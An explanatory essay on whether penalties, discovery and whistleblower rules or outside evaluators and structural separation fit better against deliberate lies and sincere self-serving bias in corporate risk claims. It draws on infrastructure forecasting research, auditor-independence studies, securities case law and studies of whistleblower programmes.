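# Choosing safeguards against deliberate deception and against sincere self-serving bias in risk claims

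## How does a lie about risk differ from a sincere self-serving belief, and why would the remedy differ?

A risk claim is a statement about how dangerous a product is or how well its maker controls the danger. Drug companies, banks, bridge builders and AI developers all make them. The people who know most about a product usually have equity, a salary, a client or a career that depends on it going ahead. Regulators, investors and the public mostly have to rely on what those people tell them.

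When someone with a stake in a risk claim understates the risk, the stake may have led them to lie, or it may have biased their judgment so that they sincerely believed the claim.

Some researchers who study public works and auditing argue that lies and sincere bias need different remedies. The usual tools against lies are penalties, liability, whistleblower protection, and discovery, the legal power to make an organisation hand over documents and testimony. The usual tools against sincere bias are outside evaluators with no stake in the result, adversarial review (review by someone whose task is to find what is wrong with a claim), and structural separation. Structural separation means that whoever judges a risk gains nothing from the answer and does not owe their job to anyone who does.

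### Lies, biased beliefs, errors and bad luck

Strategic misrepresentation, or knowing falsehood, is stating something one believes to be false, or hiding what one knows, in order to gain by it. The term is slightly broader than lying because it includes concealment. Philosophers have no agreed definition of a lie, but the most common one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and makes with the intention of deceiving the hearer about its content. On that definition, an assertion can be a lie even if it turns out to be true. An engineer who expects a valve to fail but certifies it as sound has lied, even if the valve lasts forty years. A manager who hides a bad test result and says nothing about it has asserted nothing and so, strictly, has not lied. Lying and concealment pose much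 the same problem for a regulator, and strategic misrepresentation covers both.

Sincere self-serving bias is a belief that has drifted towards what benefits the believer without the believer noticing. Philosophers discuss it as self-deception, and they disagree about nearly every part of it. Alfred Mele's account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), fits best here. On this account, a person is self-deceived when they hold a false belief because some motive led them to treat the evidence in a biased way, even though the evidence they had favoured the opposite. The conditions don't include an intention to deceive.

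Mele later added that self-deceived people consciously accept a significant chance that they are wrong, and mistakenly think their reasoning for the belief was careful and well directed. So an executive who says "I looked hard at this and I know I could be mistaken" may be describing the experience accurately and still be biased. Other philosophers insist that self-deception is intentional and that some part of the mind knows the truth. If they are right, the biased believer is more like a liar than the terms suggest. The working test is whether speakers believe what they say when they say it.

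A risk claim can also look bad afterwards because of honest error or bad luck. An honest error is a mistake caused by something other than the company's stake, such as a faulty sensor or a poor model, so there is no particular reason for it to favour the company. With bad luck, the estimate was sound but an unlikely event happened.

### Ten, four and one

Suppose a company's evidence warrants a 10% chance that its product will cause a serious accident in its first year, meaning that a competent person with no stake would reach that figure from the same evidence. An insider reviews all the evidence and comes to believe the chance is 4%, but publishes a figure of 1% for the company.

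The understatement is nine points, and it splits in two:

10 − 4 = 6 points of sincere self-serving bias

4 − 1 = 3 points of strategic misrepresentation

The numbers are invented, on the assumption that the stake causes the whole first gap. In practice, honest error would cause some of it, and an outsider could not easily tell how much.

Waiting to see whether an accident happens provides only limited evidence about a risk claim. If the true risk is 10% a year, a company that published 1% still has a 90% chance of avoiding an accident that year, while a company that correctly published 10% may have one. Across ten comparable products, each with an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one accident is about 65%, compared with about 10% if the published 1% were right. A track record can therefore eventually expose the nine-point gap, but separating the part that was a lie from the part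 that was sincere bias requires knowing what the insider believed.

### The matching argument

Take the liar first. The insider believes 4% and is deciding whether to publish 1%. Call the gain from the lower figure G, the chance of exposure p and the punishment F. A calculating liar goes ahead if

G > p × F

Suppose the lower figure brings in $20 million of extra sales, the fine for lying is $100 million, and the chance of exposure is one in ten. The expected fine is $10 million, so the lie is profitable. If protecting whistleblowers or widening discovery triples the chance of exposure, the expected fine rises to $30 million. Tripling the fine has the same effect. Either change makes the lie unprofitable, so the insider publishes the true figure of 4%.

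A heavier penalty for lying would leave the figure at 4%, because the insider who publishes it believes it and so isn't weighing a gain against a punishment. To move the figure towards 10%, a remedy has to either change how the belief forms, for instance by making the insider look at how similar products turned out, or give the judgment to somebody without a stake in it.

Now suppose instead that an outside evaluator persuades the insider that the risk is 10%, but penalties for lying haven't changed. If the company publishes whatever figure its customers want to see, it still publishes 1%. The gap is still nine points, but all of it is now due to lying. Correcting the bias hasn't helped the public, unless the evaluator can publish too. A remedy for one cause may therefore not change the published number unless it is combined with the remedy for the other.

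The weakest step is the claim that believers make no comparison. They do not weigh the punishment for lying, but they may still respond to the consequences of being wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele and some psychologists explain why desire biases some beliefs and not others by supposing that people test ideas so as to avoid whichever mistake would harm them most. If so, an accuracy incentive (a reward for being right or a penalty for being wrong, whatever the person believed) could shift the 4% itself. The matching argument is right that penalties which depend on proof of knowledge do not address a sincere believer's situation, but it does not follow that no incentive can.

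### Where the argument comes from

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared forecast and final construction costs for 258 railways, bridges, tunnels and roads worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of projects, and final costs averaged 28% above the forecast. They reasoned that if the forecasters had only been making mistakes, their errors should have scattered roughly evenly around zero. They concluded that lying best explained the pattern, but said they had not given final proof of it.

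Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, argued that better methods will help a great deal when planners want accurate forecasts, but that when planners give low figures to get a project funded, the incentives have to change to reward honesty. Flyvbjerg thought the second situation was more common. He reasoned that optimism could not be the main cause of low cost forecasts because the forecasts had not improved in seventy years, and sincere optimists would have learned from their errors in that time.

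Planners have also described incentives and pressure to misstate their estimates. "You will often as a planner know the real costs," a British transport planner told interviewers, adding that high costs reduce the chances of national funding. A young planner told the American transport scholar Martin Wachs that she had estimated two to three thousand daily passengers for a rail extension. She said an elected supervisor told her to redo the calculations and find twelve to fifteen thousand. When she refused, he asked her superior to take her off the project.

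By the end of the decade the position had softened. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, attributed forecasting failures to delusion (honest mistakes), deception, or bad luck, and called delusion and deception "complementary rather than alternative" explanations. Planners fall into delusion when they concentrate on the details of their own project and picture it going well, and the remedy is to look at the record of similar projects. Deception arises when the people proposing a project gain from its approval and know more about it than the people paying. To prevent it, they recommended transparency, accountability and shared financial risk, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. They conceded that delusion and deception are often hard to tell apart, and offered a grid for guessing which dominates.

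Their "delusion" is broader than sincere self-serving bias because it includes errors that serve nobody. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked experienced estate agents to value the same house but gave them different listing prices, chosen at random. The valuations shifted towards the listing price, yet the agents maintained afterwards that it had had no effect. The agents had no stake in the random number, so this is not self-serving bias, but the experiment does show that a professional's sincere denial of being influenced is weak evidence.

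Lopsided forecast errors don't by themselves show that forecasters lied, or even that they were biased, as Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) pointed out in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. Suppose that forecasts of projects' payoffs are right on average over all proposals, but only proposals with forecasts above some threshold are approved. The forecasts for approved projects will then be too high on average, because a proposal is more likely to be approved if its payoff is overestimated. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that this happens whenever forecasts have any influence on which projects go ahead, and that a higher threshold increases the average overestimate.

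The same thing can happen with risk. Suppose ten products each carry a 10% risk, and disinterested assessors, who err evenly in both directions, rate half of them at 6% and half at 14%. If companies launch only the products rated below 10%, every product on the market has a published risk of 6% and a real risk of 10%, though nobody has lied or fooled themselves. This kind of selection could also continue for seventy years, which weakens the point about planners failing to learn. Eliasson and Fosgerau's proof means that the statistics alone can't show that anyone lied, but it doesn't affect the evidence from interviews with planners, and they accept that deliberate deception does occur.

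In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that intentional corruption among auditors is probably the exception and unconscious bias is far more pervasive. Writing a few years after the energy company Enron collapsed, they examined how auditors' judgment is affected when company managers can largely choose and dismiss them, as managers could in the United States. They say the difference between corruption and bias matters because the two "respond to different incentives and operate in different ways". People with a stake dwell on evidence for the conclusion they want and give unwelcome evidence extra scrutiny, even when both sides of a dispute have the same information. They therefore argue for changing the structure of auditing, because punishing corrupt individuals misses most of the problem.

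Moore and colleagues list as a topic for future study exactly how corruption and bias each respond to incentives. This is a large gap because the whole argument for matching safeguards to lies or bias depends on the answer. The two literatures also disagree about the relative share of each. The Danish work leaned towards lies and the auditing work towards bias, but neither had a way to count cases.

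### Facts, judgments and promises

How easy it is to tell a lie from a sincere self-serving belief depends a good deal on the kind of claim. "We ran the crash test in March and the product passed" is a report of fact, "The risk is low" is a judgment, and "We will stop sales if the failure rate goes above 2%" is a promise.

Lies are easiest to prove in reports of fact. A test leaves logs, invoices and witnesses. If someone reports a test that never happened, and was in a position to know that, the claim can hardly be anything but a lie. The speaker's remaining defence is that somebody else misinformed them, and documents can often show whether that is true.

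Bias has the most room in judgments, because a word like "low" can't be checked against a log. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) told people that speed at tracking dots on a screen was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence, then asked them to track the dots as fast as they could. People deceived themselves only when the feedback on their performance was vague, not when it gave precise values. A dot-tracking task is very different from a safety review, but the same mechanism is a concern there, because words like "low" and "acceptable" leave room for the preferred answer.

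American securities law draws a similar line between fact and judgment. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued, under a provision that requires no proof of intent to deceive. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, but that an insincere one is, because a speaker who says "I believe" is stating as fact that they hold the belief.

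In the example, an insider who says "We believe the risk is about 4%" is telling the truth, although the evidence warrants 10%. If the insider instead says "We believe the risk is about 1%", the statement is false, and to prove that, a plaintiff needs evidence of what the insider believed, such as an email giving the 4% figure. The bias that lowered the insider's estimate from 10% to 4% leaves no such email. Moore and colleagues describe hearings in 2000 at which the American securities regulator looked for a memo showing that auditors had knowingly bent their opinions. The industry replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. If the auditors believed their own opinions, no such memo would have existed, even if those opinions were biased.

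Parts of a judgment may still be checkable. The Supreme Court left open lawsuits over factual statements within an opinion, as in "the risk is low because outside testers found no failures". It also said an opinion can mislead by omission if a reasonable investor would assume the company had looked into the matter when it had not. But a company need not disclose every fact that cuts against its view, and an insider who reached 4% after a long but thoroughly slanted inquiry would probably not be liable on either ground.

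A promise concerns the future, so there is nothing yet for it to match when it is made. Like an opinion, though, it conveys a present fact about the speaker, who is understood to intend to keep it. A company that says it will stop sales but has no intention of stopping is therefore lying. A broken promise is little proof of a lie by itself, since people sincerely misjudge what they will do. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study in which psychology students gave realistic dates for finishing their theses, then took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted. A conditional promise also requires a judgment later. Somebody has to decide whether the failure rate has passed 2%, or whether some of the failures should not count, and by then the company may have more at stake in the answer than when it made the promise.

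### One claim, several minds

The published 1% reflects both deception and sincere bias. So far both have come from a single insider, but they can also come from different people. Suppose an analyst sincerely believes the risk is 4% and reports that figure, a sales director cuts it to 1%, and the chief executive believes the 1% and signs. The chief executive is sincere, but the figure is a lie by the sales director, whose name appears nowhere on the document. Wachs heard about a local politician who got a planner to adjust a transit forecast to win a federal grant. When the project later cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the politician told the press that he had to rely on his staff. He presumably knew the forecast had been adjusted, but a successor who had inherited it could have said the same thing sincerely.

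Moore and colleagues ask how organisations come to behave deviously when most of their members want to be fair. One possibility they raise is a tacit division of labour, in which a few Machiavellian employees do most of the ethically compromising work while their colleagues act in good faith.

They also describe how one person might pass from bias to lying. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor lets it pass, partly to justify the first decision. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are working together to hide what happened in the earlier years. This account is a hypothesis, not a finding. If it is right, an investigator would find sincere opinions at the start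 and concealment at the end, and would have trouble identifying the year when bias became lying.

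## How well do discovery, liability and whistleblowers check knowing falsehood?

A company can lose more than a fine when a lie about risk comes out. Customers leave, lenders want better terms and regulators stop taking its word. Call that loss of reputation R. With G for the gain from the lie, p for the chance of exposure and F for the fine, as before, lying does not pay when

G < p × (F + R)

Suppose a company gains $20 million by publishing a risk of 1% when an insider believes it is 4%. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, a $30 million fine, though larger than the gain, has an expected cost of only $3 million. Losing another $70 million of business after exposure would raise the expected cost to $10 million, half of what the lie earns. The company would only break even if the chance of exposure doubled to one in five, or if the fine and lost business together doubled to $200 million.

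To deter a lie, the total penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of exposure. If that chance is one in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain, and if it is one in a hundred, more than a hundred times. A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond some point a larger fine adds no deterrence, and the only way left to deter the lie is to make exposure more likely.

The calculation is also different for the person who decides whether to lie. Hopkins (2012), in *Private Enforcement of Securities Laws and Financial Reporting Choices*, reports that directors and executives personally contribute about 0.4% of the average settlement when shareholders sue over misleading statements. Companies and their insurers pay most of it. Suppose an executive will earn a $2 million bonus if a product launches, and a lie about its risk has a one-in-three chance of ending in a $50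 million settlement. The executive's expected share is about $67,000. The lie would still be worthwhile for them unless exposure also cost them about $5.8 million in future pay and standing.

Gary Winnick, the founder of the telecoms company Global Crossing, made one of the largest personal payments on record when he put $55 million towards a settlement. He had made over $730 million by selling shares before the company collapsed. The settlement does not prove that he lied, but a payment that size would not deter anyone with that much to gain, even if exposure were certain.

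### How much comes to light

The fall of the audit firm Arthur Andersen gave economists a way to estimate how many lies stay hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001, when the scandal over its client Enron broke. Its other clients soon had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) had strong reasons to examine those companies closely.

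In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared how often frauds that began before the scandal came to light at former Andersen clients and at other companies. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and earlier research had found Andersen's clients no worse than other auditors' clients. If the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed fraud three times as often, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of frauds, since even the extra scrutiny may have missed some.

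Their best estimate is that 33% of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The estimate varies with the measure used, at 29% for frauds that auditors exposed and 52% for cases that led to enforcement releases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They also estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

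If p is one third, the total penalty must be more than three times the gain to deter a lie. Dyck and colleagues use an earlier estimate that a company's shares lose 25% of their value when a fraud is exposed. A company worth $1 billion would then have a one-in-three chance of losing $250 million, or an expected loss of about $83 million. That should deter many lies, so it is a little surprising that one in ten large companies commits fraud anyway. Executives may be weighing their own gains and losses rather than the company's, or they may underestimate the chance of exposure. It may also be that many of these "frauds" are not calculated lies.

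The data can't rule out that last possibility. Securities fraud legally requires intent, which Dyck and colleagues say is the one element they cannot establish, because the cases settle before a verdict. Nearly all the evidence on exposure has the same problem. Researchers can observe accounts a company later corrected or suits it paid to settle, but some of the people responsible will have believed what they signed.

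The one-third figure may also be too high for risk claims. False accounts tend to be exposed eventually because the missing cash has to be explained. A company that publishes a 1% annual accident risk when it believes the risk is 4% will probably have no accident that year, and its accounts will show no discrepancy.

### Getting hold of the documents

Discovery raises the chance of exposure by letting an opponent read what people inside the company wrote at the time. It is particularly useful against lies because those documents may include an email like the insider's, which gave the 4% figure.

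The best-known case is tobacco. For decades American cigarette companies publicly disputed that smoking caused disease and that nicotine was addictive. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's top lawyer wrote privately that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". A paralegal leaked that memo in 1994, along with thousands of other pages. The same year Minnesota and a health insurer sued the industry, and the companies had to produce tens of millions of pages in discovery. The 1998 settlement required them to open the documents to the public. In 2006 a federal judge, drawing heavily on internal documents, found that the companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

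The files remained available after the lawsuit, so researchers and later litigants could search them without having to fight for access again. But the memo was thirty-one years old when it leaked, and the companies had sold cigarettes throughout that time.

Minnesota's terms were also unusual, because the parties to a lawsuit often agree to keep discovered documents confidential. A settlement can then end the case before anyone presents the documents in court. The company pays something like F and avoids much of R, and the next person it has misled has to start again without the documents.

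The US Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995 because it was worried about "fishing expeditions". Under that law, shareholders who sue for fraud get no documents through discovery until their complaint has survived the company's motion to dismiss. To survive, the complaint has to set out specific facts that strongly suggest the speaker had the required state of mind. Shareholders therefore need some evidence of what executives knew before they can read the papers most likely to contain it. As Hopkins points out, they have to build the complaint from public information or from what a whistleblower tells them.

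### What happened when suits became harder to bring

These suits rest on knowledge-based liability, which arises only if the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. If the threat of such suits deters misstatements, companies should misreport more when a court makes it harder to plead knowledge.

In July 1999 a federal appeals court did so for part of the country. In a case against the computer maker Silicon Graphics, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, ruled that shareholders must plead facts strongly suggesting "deliberate recklessness". The Los Angeles Times, in *Ruling Tightens Standard in Investors' Fraud Suits* (1999), reported a major victory for California's high-technology companies. The ruling came as a surprise because the Ninth Circuit had been one of the easiest places to bring a suit. Most suits end up in the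 district where the company has its headquarters, so companies based outside the Ninth Circuit could serve as a comparison group.

Hopkins compared the two groups over the two years before the ruling and the two years after it. He focused on companies with assets above $100 million in the industries that shareholders sued most often, such as software, electronics and biotechnology. Among those in the Ninth Circuit, discretionary revenue, which is revenue beyond what a statistical model of the company predicts, rose by an average of $13.5 million, or 3.7% of the quarter's revenue. Such a rise suggests that managers have started to record sales more aggressively. The likelihood that these companies would issue accounts they later had to correct for apparently deliberate rule-breaking also rose by nearly 3% relative to companies elsewhere.

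The published version, *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (Hopkins, 2018), again found a rise in corrected accounts, concentrated among the companies most likely to face suits with merit.

The revenue result may partly reflect companies moving from excessive caution to normal practice, rather than becoming dishonest. Before the ruling, the high-risk companies in the Ninth Circuit had reported unusually low discretionary revenue. Afterwards, it rose only to the level of their peers in other states. The corrected accounts are harder to explain this way, since a company corrects its accounts when they broke the rules.

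In *Does Litigation Encourage or Deter Real Earnings Management?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Sterling Huang, Sugata Roychowdhury and Ewa Sletten report that the same ruling also affected business decisions. After the ruling, companies in the Ninth Circuit did more to raise the current year's profit by cutting research or overproducing stock, which breaks no accounting rule. Their explanation is that managers who do this usually have to mislead somebody about the reason. Green Mountain Coffee, for example, told investors that its growing inventory reflected booming demand. When sales later fell short, shareholders sued, alleging that managers had misrepresented the business.

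However, Li, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of shareholder litigation risk on income smoothing*, found that one kind of distortion decreased after the ruling. Companies did less income smoothing, the practice of making profits look steadier than they are. The threat of a suit may encourage managers to hide swings in profit that could upset shareholders.

A single ruling is a weak basis for all this. The Ninth Circuit contains Silicon Valley, so the dot-com bubble, which grew and burst in these years, could have affected the results. Franke, Huang and Li (2021), in *Securities Law Precedents, Litigation Risk, and Misreporting*, also point out that three other appeals courts ruled on accounting cases in 1999, so the law was changing in the comparison group too. They instead used 438 appeals court precedents to measure how lenient each circuit had become towards companies over time.

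Where precedents were one standard deviation more lenient (about three extra dismissals), the odds that shareholders would sue a misreporting company were about 10% lower, and the odds that a company misreported in the first place were about 23% higher. That is an increase in misreporting from roughly 10% of cases to 12%.

The increase came entirely from misreporting in which the managers' intent was hard to judge, and clearly fraudulent misreporting did not change. The journal version, *Securities law precedents, legal liability, and financial reporting quality* (Franke, Huang and colleagues, 2024), likewise found that lenient precedents reduced lawsuits mainly in the less egregious cases.

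Shareholders who can point to an obvious fraud have a strong case even in a lenient court, so leniency barely changes the chance that such a fraud is exposed. Leniency matters in ambiguous cases, where a court could see the managers as either careful liars or optimists. Misreporting in these cases responds to the threat of a suit, but Franke and colleagues can't tell which kind of manager is responding.

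All these studies share a weakness that *The Impact of Litigation Risk on the Commission and Detection* (2026) calls partial observability, meaning that researchers see misreporting only after somebody has found it. In the Silicon Graphics studies, this probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. If weaker suits uncovered less misreporting, that alone should have reduced the number of corrected accounts, but the number rose. The evidence makes it fairly likely that shareholder suits deter some misstatement, but the size of the effect and how much of the misstatement was knowing are much less certain.

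The American Accounting Association describes research in which companies published fewer earnings forecasts after the Ninth Circuit ruling made suits harder to win, and again after Nevada lowered the risk of suits by changing its corporate law in 2001. Critics of liability might have hoped that companies would become more open.

### Who speaks, and what it costs them

A court usually can't act on a fraud until someone notices it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find who started its exposure, which was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whose warnings became famous.

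Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than the auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%. Shareholders' law firms exposed only 3%, so lawsuits seem to punish known frauds more than they uncover new ones.

Employees are best placed to notice knowing falsehood, but most of them say nothing. Of the employees in the study who came forward under their own names, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly altered as a result. Some had to leave their industry or their town. A lawyer for one whistleblower at Xerox said his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again". These employees had all decided that speaking was worth it, and others who expected worse presumably kept quiet.

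A whistleblower faces a condition much like the liar's. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, sets it out for people who sue under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets private citizens sue companies that overbill the government and keep a share of the proceeds. They sue when

chance of winning × share of the recovery × money recovered > cost of speaking

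Whistleblowers risk damage to their careers as well as legal bills. Protection against retaliation reduces these risks, and rewards give them more reason to report. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower's share is 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

Suing offers most whistleblowers little money for risking a career in medicine or management. Of 3,269 completed health care suits in Leder-Luis's data, 35.7% recovered any money, and the median payment to a whistleblower was $250,000. Multiplying the two gives about $89,000. A few whistleblowers receive far more. The successful ones in Dyck and colleagues' sample of large companies collected $46.7 million on average.

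Money does seem to bring people forward. Dyck and colleagues compared health care, where whistleblowers can win False Claims Act rewards because the government pays many of the bills, with all other industries. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. The gap remained after accounting for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. They found no sign that the job protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, but this is weak evidence because the whole study includes only a few dozen employee whistleblowers. The result is still plausible, since a promise of reinstatement at a hostile company might persuade fewer people than a financial reward.

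### Do rewards prevent fraud?

Exposing more frauds is useful mainly if it discourages future ones. Leder-Luis tested whether whistleblower suits had this effect in Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people. He examined four groups of successful suits, involving hundreds of defendants, and tracked Medicare's spending on the types of care the whistleblowers had called fraudulent. He estimated what would have happened without the suits by building a comparison from other types of care whose costs had been growing similarly.

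The suits produced $1.9 billion in settlements. Over five years, Medicare spent $18.9 billion less on the disputed care than the comparison predicted, after subtracting any increase in spending on substitutes. Federal agencies spent under $108.5 million on the whole system of whistleblower suits in 2018. Much of the saving could come from providers who had not been sued but saw what happened to others.

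These were some of the largest successful cases, so an average suit probably saves much less. Leder-Luis also doesn't estimate what would happen without the False Claims Act. Nor does a fall in billing necessarily mean that providers lied less. *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, by Leder-Luis and Malani, defines fraud as any divergence between the care a patient qualifies for, the care they receive and the care the provider bills for. That definition would include a hospital that had sincerely convinced itself that a generous reading of the rules was correct.

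There is similar evidence for company accounts. In 2011 the SEC set up a whistleblower reward programme under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. According to Berger and Lee, a whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. Because the programme covered all public companies at almost the same time, there is no obvious comparison group.

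*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies that state whistleblower laws already covered with companies that they did not. Before 2011, some states rewarded people who reported accounting fraud at companies in which the state pension fund had invested. Employees at those companies already had a reason to speak, so the federal programme should have made less difference there. At the companies that no state law had covered, a score that estimates the likelihood of fraud from patterns in a company's accounts fell by up to 22%, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*. Wiedman and Zhu also concluded that the programme deterred aggressive reporting, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018).

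A lower score means a company's accounts look less like those of past offenders. Managers may be telling fewer lies, or they may be checking optimistic estimates more carefully because any colleague might report them. Either would be welcome, but only fewer lies would support the claim that whistleblowers are a remedy for lying in particular.

Both reward schemes also fit risk claims poorly because they pay a share of recovered money, and usually there is money to recover only after a loss. An engineer who reveals that a company has hidden a 10% chance of disaster may prevent enormous harm and be entitled to nothing. Leder-Luis notes the same gap in Medicare, where whistleblowers receive a share of the money recovered for past overbilling but nothing for the future fraud they deter.

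### Delay, secrecy and weak suits

The median health care suit in Leder-Luis's data took 964 days, or more than two and a half years, from filing to closure. Courts keep these suits under seal while the government decides whether to join them, and his data include fewer cases after 2012 because many were still sealed. Taxpayers can wait this long to recover money, but people deciding whether to use a dangerous product need the information before the case closes. A company also may not care much about a penalty that comes after its product is obsolete.

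Meritless suits weaken deterrence in a way that the simple condition hides. Suppose an honest company also has some chance, q, of having to pay as if it had lied. It can't avoid that cost by telling the truth, so the threat that separates lying from honesty is

(p − q) × (F + R)

If liars have a one-in-three chance of paying $100 million and honest companies have a one-in-ten chance, a liar's expected payment is about $33 million and an honest company's is $10 million, so the deterrent to lying is only about $23 million. If shareholders sued every company whose share price dropped and recovered the same amount each time, liars and honest companies would be equally likely to pay, and the suits would deter no lies.

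The size of q in practice is unclear. Dyck and colleagues started with 501 shareholder suits against large American companies and removed more than half by excluding dismissed cases, settlements under $3 million and several unrelated types of dispute. Rewards might tempt employees to invent claims, but Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of frivolous suits in health care than in other industries. Dismissal is also a poor guide to merit. Leder-Luis notes that a whistleblower may drop a good case because it costs too much, and a risk-averse company may settle a bad one.

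### When nobody inside knows of a lie

Discovery, liability and whistleblowing all depend on someone who knows that a statement is false, or on a document that shows it. A company can limit how many people know without silencing anyone. If an analyst who believes the risk is 4% never sees the published figure of 1%, and the staff who see that figure never hear of the analyst's estimate, only the person who changed the number could expose the lie. And if the whole company sincerely believes the figure it publishes, employees have no lie to report, however large the reward.

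The usual reply is that insiders can reveal disagreement as well as lies. In January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight. The managers may well have believed the launch was safe enough, but the engineers' testimony to the presidential commission on the accident showed that people who knew the rockets well had examined the same risk and reached the opposite conclusion.

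In the running example, suppose a second analyst estimated 10%, but a manager who honestly believed 4% set that estimate aside, and the company published 4%. Nobody would have lied, but a regulator who learned of the 10% estimate and the reasoning behind it would be much better placed to question the published figure. Discovery can also reveal the disagreement if the analyst put it in writing.

So exposure can help correct sincere bias if at least one insider doesn't share it. But the law gives that person little help. The SEC's whistleblower programme rewards tips about violations of securities law, and an honest difference of opinion is not a violation. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court said a company's opinion could mislead investors if it left out that the company's own lawyers had advised the opposite. But the Court also said a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts when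 six senior colleagues had approved, even if the junior lawyer turned out to be right.

Protection for dissenters would have to cover people who disclose a disagreement about risk without alleging that anyone broke the law. Some of them would be wrong, and some would have grudges. In nearly a third of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee who spoke up, the employee had sued for wrongful dismissal. The researchers could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for speaking up or the employee had spoken up in revenge.

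## What do penalties for lying do to people who believe what they say?

In 2000, securities regulators searched for an incriminating memo, but an auditor who sincerely believed a biased opinion would not have written one. Moore and colleagues compare the regulators' task to proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer, because any single bad audit has several possible causes. Incriminating evidence does sometimes emerge, as it did at Waste Management, which overstated its profits by $1.43 billion over five years while its auditor, Arthur Andersen, helped to hide the real figures. But regulators who wait for such evidence will take no action on most biased audits.

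After Enron, Congress made chief executives and finance chiefs personally liable for inaccurate financial reports. Moore and colleagues object that this, too, was a search for individuals to blame, and did little to change how companies hire and pay their auditors.

They also doubt that auditors give much weight to penalties that may never come. Suppose refusing to approve a client's accounts would cost an audit partner $200,000 of income this year, while approving them would carry a 5% chance of a $4 million loss in a lawsuit years later. The expected losses are equal, but they argue that people tend to gamble on the uncertain later loss rather than accept the certain one now. The penalties facing audit firms had also shrunk. Before 1995, a court could make one defendant in a securities fraud case pay all the damages. Congress then changed the law so that each defendant generally paid only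 its own share.

This argument about timing also applies to liars, since a partner who is comparing lost income with a possible lawsuit presumably knows that something is wrong with the accounts. The argument about sincere bias depends instead on whom auditors answer to. Research on accountability suggests that people who must justify themselves to a powerful audience with known views tend to shift their own views toward that audience's, and can do so without noticing. An auditor may answer to clients every week and to a court once in a career, if ever. By the time a court becomes relevant, the auditor may already believe what the client wanted.

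Moore and colleagues think accountability may still be useful, and that the best answer may be to give practitioners opposing interests strong enough to make them criticise their own work. They think courts can't do this because lawsuits are slow and uncertain and reach only the worst cases. That leaves open whether a faster and more certain incentive could change what people believe.

### Paying people to be right

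The ideal experiment would threaten sincere believers with a penalty for lying and check whether their beliefs became more accurate. Incentives for accuracy are easier to test, and sincere believers have more reason to respond to them. If a reward for being right doesn't change a belief, a penalty that applies only to liars is even less likely to.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases in which a company's accounts pushed the limits of the rules. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The cases were hypothetical, and the auditors had good reason to be on guard. They had all come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and the consent form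 they signed mentioned auditor bias in its title.

A second experiment, which used real money, put 112 people into groups of four, made up of the buyer of a company, the seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same information. After advising their side, the agents wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value given by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, and both averages were outside the range that earned the bonus.

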